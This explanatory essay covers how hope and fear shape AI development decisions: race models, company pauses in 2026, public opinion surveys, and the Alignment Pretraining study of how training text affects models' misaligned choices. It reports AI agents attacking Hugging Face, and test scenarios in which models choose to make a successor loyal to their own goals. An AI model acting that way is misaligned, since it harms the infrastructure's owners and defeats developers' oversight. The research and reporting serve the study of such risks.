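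The figure of 58% may be too high for AI because developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors aren't independent. If they all made exactly the same error, five developers would be no more dangerous than one. But people who thought advanced AI was too dangerous had good reason not to found AI companies, so the remaining developers may be more optimistic than average, which would make the problem worse.

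Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors should share what they know, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or agree to follow a majority vote. With five actors, a vote goes wrong only if at least three make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time under the same assumptions. Biologists similarly agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research (combining genes from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines in February 1975. A vote among AI companies would still exclude almost everyone who would bear the risk.

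*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to all decision-makers. An ideally rational developer would notice that her rivals had held back and ask whether she had missed something. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, but doubt that people can reliably reason this way.

Excessive pessimism can cause the opposite mistake. If a treaty needs five countries to ratify it and its true value is one standard deviation above zero, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is also about 58%. A good agreement to slow AI could fail because a single government was too pessimistic about whether the others would comply.

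A more serious objection is that many people in the past did a lot of good by defying the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that rules against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past, although people may remember the successes better than the failures. But extinction differs from most of those failures because nobody would be left to learn from it.

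### Racing with a clear view of the danger

Developers may also take excessive risks because they fear losing to a rival, even if they know exactly how dangerous their systems are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

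A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the best choices for n teams lead to

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

or to no risk at all if μ is at least e × n. Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table assumes that μ is 1, which means that dropping all safety gains a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

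| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 39% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in each of these cases. A leader who sees another team close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. These numbers aren't forecasts, since real companies don't choose safety once and then run a single race. The model is about rivalry and information about rivals, not optimism itself, because every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

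Fear can drive people to develop a dangerous technology as strongly as hope can. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

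A similar fear can justify launching a system that its developer considers too dangerous. With the payoffs used earlier, launching at a 15% risk is worth −0.5, so she should refuse. But if a rival would otherwise launch at a 25% risk, which is worth −1.5, she can claim that her launch makes the world safer. This may help explain how Hubinger can put the risk of extinction above 10% and still work at Anthropic.

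The argument depends on her launch replacing the rival's. If both launch and their risks are independent, the chance of a disaster rises to about 36%, higher than if she had stayed out. Amodei answers that Anthropic's example can lead rivals to become more careful, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's effect on its rivals' safety outweighs its effect on their speed.

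### How hope can make cooperation easier

In the same model, hope could reduce the danger. A company that expects everyone to get the new medicines and a share of the wealth, whoever builds the technology, has a low e and little reason to cut corners. If nobody knows who is ahead, reducing e from 1 to 0.2 lowers the risk with five teams from 80% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

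If the winner of a race to develop advanced AI could keep all the benefits, larger benefits would give everyone more reason to race. Governments would probably reduce rivalry more by credibly promising to share the gains, perhaps through a treaty or an international fund, than by persuading people that the gains will be enormous.

Excessive pessimism can also do harm. Romer thinks pessimism is more likely to lead to denial, delay and apathy than to action. He criticizes the Club of Rome, which warned in the 1970s that the economy would collapse as fossil fuels ran out, for being too eager to create a sense of urgency. He says the real problem was that the Earth contained too much fossil fuel. Romer was writing about climate change and offers no experimental evidence, so his claim about motivation is only a plausible hypothesis for AI.

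Fear can also produce a badly designed pause, with problems such as the secret or military projects that Bostrom warns about. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide far better evidence, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says slowing down would give society more time to decide how to use AI, a benefit that a pause in 2023 would have offered too.

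### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Executives' decisions in 2026 could help show whether confidence affects the risks companies accept, but outsiders know only what the companies did and how they explained it. The companies did not publish estimates of the risk before and after each decision, and nobody can observe what less hopeful executives would have done. The details of each decision can still make some explanations for it more likely than others.

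In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition best explains the change, because the new condition depends on rivals' progress rather than the safety of Anthropic's models. Confidence may also have played a part, since a company has a better excuse for continuing if it believes it is more careful than the rivals who would overtake it.

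OpenAI's pause in August looks more like a response to new evidence. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Rivalry hadn't disappeared in the preceding weeks, so it can't easily explain why the company paused when it did.

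OpenAI did not hold back for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. At a staff meeting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company short of computing power loses less by slowing its research, so the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to accept losses for safety, though this doesn't show that its safety concerns were insincere.

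OpenAI paused again later in September, after further security failures. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. New evidence again explains the timing better than a change in general outlook, since the company kept saying it was imperative to build smarter AI. It is hard to judge how much the September pause set OpenAI back in total, because it was still unclear around the end of November whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report.

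### Anthropic's slower pace

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which he thinks has greatly sped up progress since about the summer. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

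Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate the pace of development, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei added that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

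Amodei's confidence hardly seems to have changed during the autumn. In November he still believed that people could build AI safely, and he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. New evidence therefore explains why he wanted to slow down better than a change in confidence does. His confidence helps explain why he didn't want to stop, but he also cited the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first.

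Anthropic then slowed some of its own work. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. It also introduced a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt.

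Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Competition probably explains much of the difference, because he presumably sees the same danger with or without such a law. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment, so caution about an untested rule may also explain some of it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more critical of Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. It listed the delay as a risk in its October stock-market prospectus, a month before Amodei presented it as an example for others. Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts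 that a delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

This is a good reason not to treat the delay as proof of great caution. But six weeks isn't trivial if, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei says it probably lost a significant part of its lead by doing so.

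Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, which mostly republishes other outlets' work. It is unclear from the releases whether Google saw less danger or just a chance to gain on its competitors. Either way, a cautious company can't slow frontier development alone if another is willing to continue.

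### What governments chose

President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is an argument from competition, but it also relies on confidence that the winner will stay in charge, because a country wins nothing by being the first to build a system it can't control.

The Chinese reaction was also about rivalry. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If each government believes that the other wants a slowdown only to get ahead, more evidence of danger may not be enough for an agreement.

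Trump did accept some precautions. In late September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure requires anyone to slow down. That could be because the government recognised some of the risk but cared more about staying ahead, or because it was confident that companies could manage the risk themselves. The decisions alone can't show which mattered more.

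### Limits that loosen as confidence grows

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their systems passed each of a series of capability thresholds.

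This rule is a form of conditional confidence, and it would be sensible if the confidence came from good tests. But if each company judged its own safeguards, the most optimistic company would loosen its limits first and the others would feel pressure to follow. Webtekno notes that OpenAI did not propose a way to enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

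OpenAI also plans to publish its progress on this measure. In the race model, a leader who learns that rivals are close may be tempted to cut safety, so publishing could make the race more dangerous. If companies had an agreement on thresholds, though, publishing could make the race safer, because they can't enforce one without knowing how capable each other's models are.

Outside evaluators could judge a company's safeguards more independently, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them access. Zvi reports that neither has yet provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

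## Do hopeful or fearful messages change what people and AI models do?

Voters can push governments to restrict AI or leave it alone, so it matters how they feel about AI and whether they act on those feelings. Some writers also think what people write about AI affects how AI systems behave, because developers train the systems on that writing.

### How people feel about AI

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to McClain and Park (2026) in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The Pew survey included 3,488 people and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of the rise in concern since 2021 came in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the overall share has hardly changed since 2023.

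Younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions, however. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Young people may be worrying about work, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024.

Pew's question asks about feelings and offers a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, so a different question might give a different result. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. In all of them, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The result was closest to even in a Quinnipiac poll that offered a plain choice, where 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite.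 In another Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, so this doesn't mean they think extinction is likely.

Some studies find more optimism. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most people were optimistic about AI and disagreed with extreme negative statements. Someone can disagree with those statements and still be more concerned than excited, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Online studies also often rely on volunteers, and Roser left out such polls because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

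The survey question closest to the welfare of future generations is about AI's effect on society over the next twenty years. Only 16% of Americans expected a positive effect and 40% expected a negative one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults, described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People who work with AI are more hopeful, but perhaps not by as much as earlier surveys suggested. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. Pew's 2025 figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public.

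Americans are gloomy about AI, but not because they think it is useless. In *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Convincing people that AI will be very capable may therefore make them more worried.

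*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports less concern about AI in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed in 2025 than in the United States. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in China and Indonesia are richer and more urban than the population. It also asked about current products, and someone who likes those may still fear future AI.

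Feelings about AI are also a poor guide to what people do with it. Between 2024 and 2026, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, yet the share who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. This doesn't show that the concern is shallow, since a person can use a chatbot at work and still vote for strict rules. But we can't tell from surveys of mood alone whether people will act on how they feel.

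### Optimism about one's own chances

People tend to expect good luck for themselves. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their chances of 42 events, such as owning a home or getting divorced, with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which can't be true of students as a whole.

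Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that part of this result may be a statistical illusion. If 5% of students will get a disease and everyone knows who they are, the other 95% can truthfully say their risk is below average. The students' average answer would then look too optimistic even though nobody had made a mistake. This criticism applies mainly to rare misfortunes, so it probably doesn't explain everything Weinstein found.

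His result applies only partly to AI. A student can hope that a disease will strike someone else, but no one can expect to survive human extinction. The bias could matter more for people who build AI. If every developer believes it is more careful than its rivals, each has a reason to stay ahead, and most of them must be wrong. But nobody has shown that a general human bias makes AI executives think this way, and some companies are more careful than others.

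Weinstein also found a partial remedy. He asked students to list what affected their own chances, then showed these lists to other students. The readers became less optimistic about themselves, apparently because they noticed that others had advantages too. Developers might similarly become more realistic about their own safety work by reading their competitors' plans in detail.

### Which hopes lead people to act

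Climate researchers have studied how hope and fear affect action more than AI researchers have. In 2019, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues published an analysis of national surveys of Americans that distinguished two kinds of hope about global warming. People who were hopeful because they saw others taking action or thought humans could solve the problem were more likely to support climate policies and to take political action, such as contacting officials. People whose hope came from trusting God or nature to take care of the problem were less likely to do either.

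Doubts divided in the same way. People who doubted that enough was being done tended to be more engaged, while those who thought nothing could be done tended to be less engaged. This fits the earlier distinction between conditional and unconditional confidence, but the surveys can't show cause and effect. For instance, campaigning may make people hopeful because they meet others who care.

Experiments, which can test causes, give less support to hopeful messages. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding had 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress on carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic message were less motivated to cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one, largely because the problem seemed less threatening. News that developers have made AI safer could have a similar effect even if it is true. A message about what people could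 still do may work differently, since it doesn't suggest that the danger has passed.

Fear motivates people, at least a little. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, covering about 27,000 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw a frightening message would score higher than one who didn't about 58% of the time. The messages worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear made things worse. Fear of misaligned AI might lead to less action than fear of disease, because one person can do little about AI alone, while a smoker who is afraid of lung cancer can quit.

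Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, that tested eleven short climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects differed between easy actions and those that took more effort. Bleak facts meant to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but by less than 3%. None of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

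Advocates for future generations often hope that imagining those people will change minds, and the letter does seem to shift opinions slightly. The tree-planting result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a moving essay or video about AI will lead to months of campaigning, though voting and writing to a politician take less effort than the tree-planting task did.

### Can the promise of a fix make people careless?

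If people hear that a technology will solve a problem, they may stop trying to solve it in other ways. Climate researchers have tested whether this happens with solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Their research is a useful comparison for claims that future AI systems will work out how to make themselves safe.

Most of the experiments found no such carelessness. Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 Germans a chance to pay to offset carbon emissions, and those who had learned about the particles spent more than those who hadn't. Todd Cherry and colleagues told some Americans about solar geoengineering before asking how they would vote on a carbon tax, and found that this did not reduce support for the tax. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues with about 3,000 people in the United States and England,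 reading about geoengineering made people less divided over the evidence for climate change.

One likely reason is that spraying particles into the sky sounds alarming, and people may conclude that the climate is in serious trouble if scientists are considering it. More comforting technologies can have the opposite effect. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which weakened their support for cutting emissions.

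The effect of a message about AI may therefore depend on whether the promised fix sounds frightening or soothing. "We will need AI systems to police other AI systems" might worry people, while "our researchers are solving alignment" might calm them. Both are guesses, because the experiments were about climate. The participants were also members of the public who had nothing to gain from delay. A company that profits from fast development could use the prospect of a fix as an excuse, and surveys of the public can't rule that out.

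### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of existential risk research often say that it draws attention away from AI's present harms, such as false information and discrimination against job applicants. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

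Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. People apparently don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

This is the best evidence on the question because it tests messages about AI itself rather than relying on a comparison with the climate. It still leaves part of the critics' complaint open because, although a reader can worry about two things at once, a parliament has limited time for debate and a foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction research and discrimination. The experiments also measured concern immediately after people read a few headlines, so they don't show whether frightening headlines about AI make people support regulation months later or act to get it.

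### Can writing about AI shape AI?

In an essay on the benefits of AI, Rudolf and Florence suggest that people who dwell on catastrophe might help to cause it. They compare this to the myth of Oedipus, whose father tried to escape a prophecy and so brought it about. Warnings can attract people to a dangerous technology. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI. Rudolf and Florence also point to a more direct way this could happen, through the text that developers use to train AI models.

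A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining. Much of the text about AI in that collection is fiction about murderous machines or research on how AI might deceive people. If the model then receives a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant", it may respond as the AIs in those texts would. Developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but this post-training may not remove everything the model learned earlier.

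Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models of the same size that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. For one model, they removed most of the text about AI. For two others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well.

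They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not others, so the researchers could test whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

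| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The added bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to those scenarios. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51% is about what chance would produce. Removing the ordinary text about AI reduced misaligned choices, which is better evidence that bad examples do harm. But this also removed neutral and positive material, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from losing the frightening parts.

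The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training.

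These models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and picking one of two answers is much easier than behaving well during weeks of independent work. The researchers also used simpler post-training than leading companies do, and could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance. Good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. In tests of general ability, the models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average.

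Even if the results hold for larger models, they don't give people much reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. These small models learned mainly from 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), and a 10,000-token essay would be one fifty-millionth of that. It would take half a million such essays to match the added documents. Many of the good examples also described the misaligned choice and explained why the AI rejected it, so a model can apparently learn about danger and still behave well. Developers can easily add such examples, whereas the public would lose a great deal if researchers stopped discussing faults they had found. The strongest case for leaving something out of the training text is for details that could help a model avoid being caught, such as how developers monitor its reasoning.

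The helpful documents in the experiment showed AI systems making good decisions. They did not predict a wonderful future, so the experiment provides no evidence that cheerful forecasts about AI make models safer.

### What AI models say about the future of AI

If people increasingly ask chatbots what to think, the chatbots' own attitudes could affect public opinion. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study which found that popular models express more positive attitudes than people do about AI with human-level abilities. That study appears to be *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025), which gave a 39-question survey to seven models and three groups of people. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' averages ranged from 3.32 to 4.12, while people averaged 2.97, almost exactly neutral.

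The finding was already old when it made the news. The study tested models including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, which companies have long since replaced. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, an account from inside the project, explains part of the delay. One journal rejected the manuscript in July 2024, and the editor who handled it worked for a company whose model was in the study. The team complained of a conflict of interest and says it never received a reply.

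Newer models' answers about AI include risks as well as praise. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported 241 models' estimates of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the same range for AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. A positive attitude toward AI is compatible with a 10% estimate, and many researchers hold both. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, and deliberate misuse was in hardly any.

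More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models tend to cost more, so the higher estimates could reflect some knowledge of the models' own abilities, or may just reflect better recall of what people have published. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Letting them reason for longer hardly changed their estimates.

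Models may also be biased about probabilities in general. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about everyday situations such as exams and business projects. Each model estimated the chance of a good outcome and, separately, the chance of the matching bad one. They scored the answers as

skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

and called a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, and only two of Anthropic's larger models had negative ones. Post-training changed the scores considerably, raising them in Meta's Llama models and lowering them in Alibaba's Qwen models.

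However, these scores are weak evidence of optimism. Suppose a model gives a student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing. Its score is 60 − (100 − 50) = 10. If it gives her a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, its score is still 10, even though both estimates are more pessimistic. A positive score shows only that the two estimates add up to more than 100%, which could happen because the model overestimates whichever outcome it is asked about.

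There is better evidence that a model's slant can affect its users. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved towards it. A chatbot might also reinforce the mood its user is already in. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans* that models tend to match the emotional tone of a prompt, and that people lean towards the positive when they ask about their own futures. The replies could therefore strengthen unrealistic hopes, but the study included only 60 people and did not show that anyone's expectations changed.

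Chatbots could also make opinion more uniform. Worried and relaxed users who ask about extinction may well both hear that the risk is around 10%, whichever company's model they use. They could easily mistake these similar answers for agreement among independent experts.
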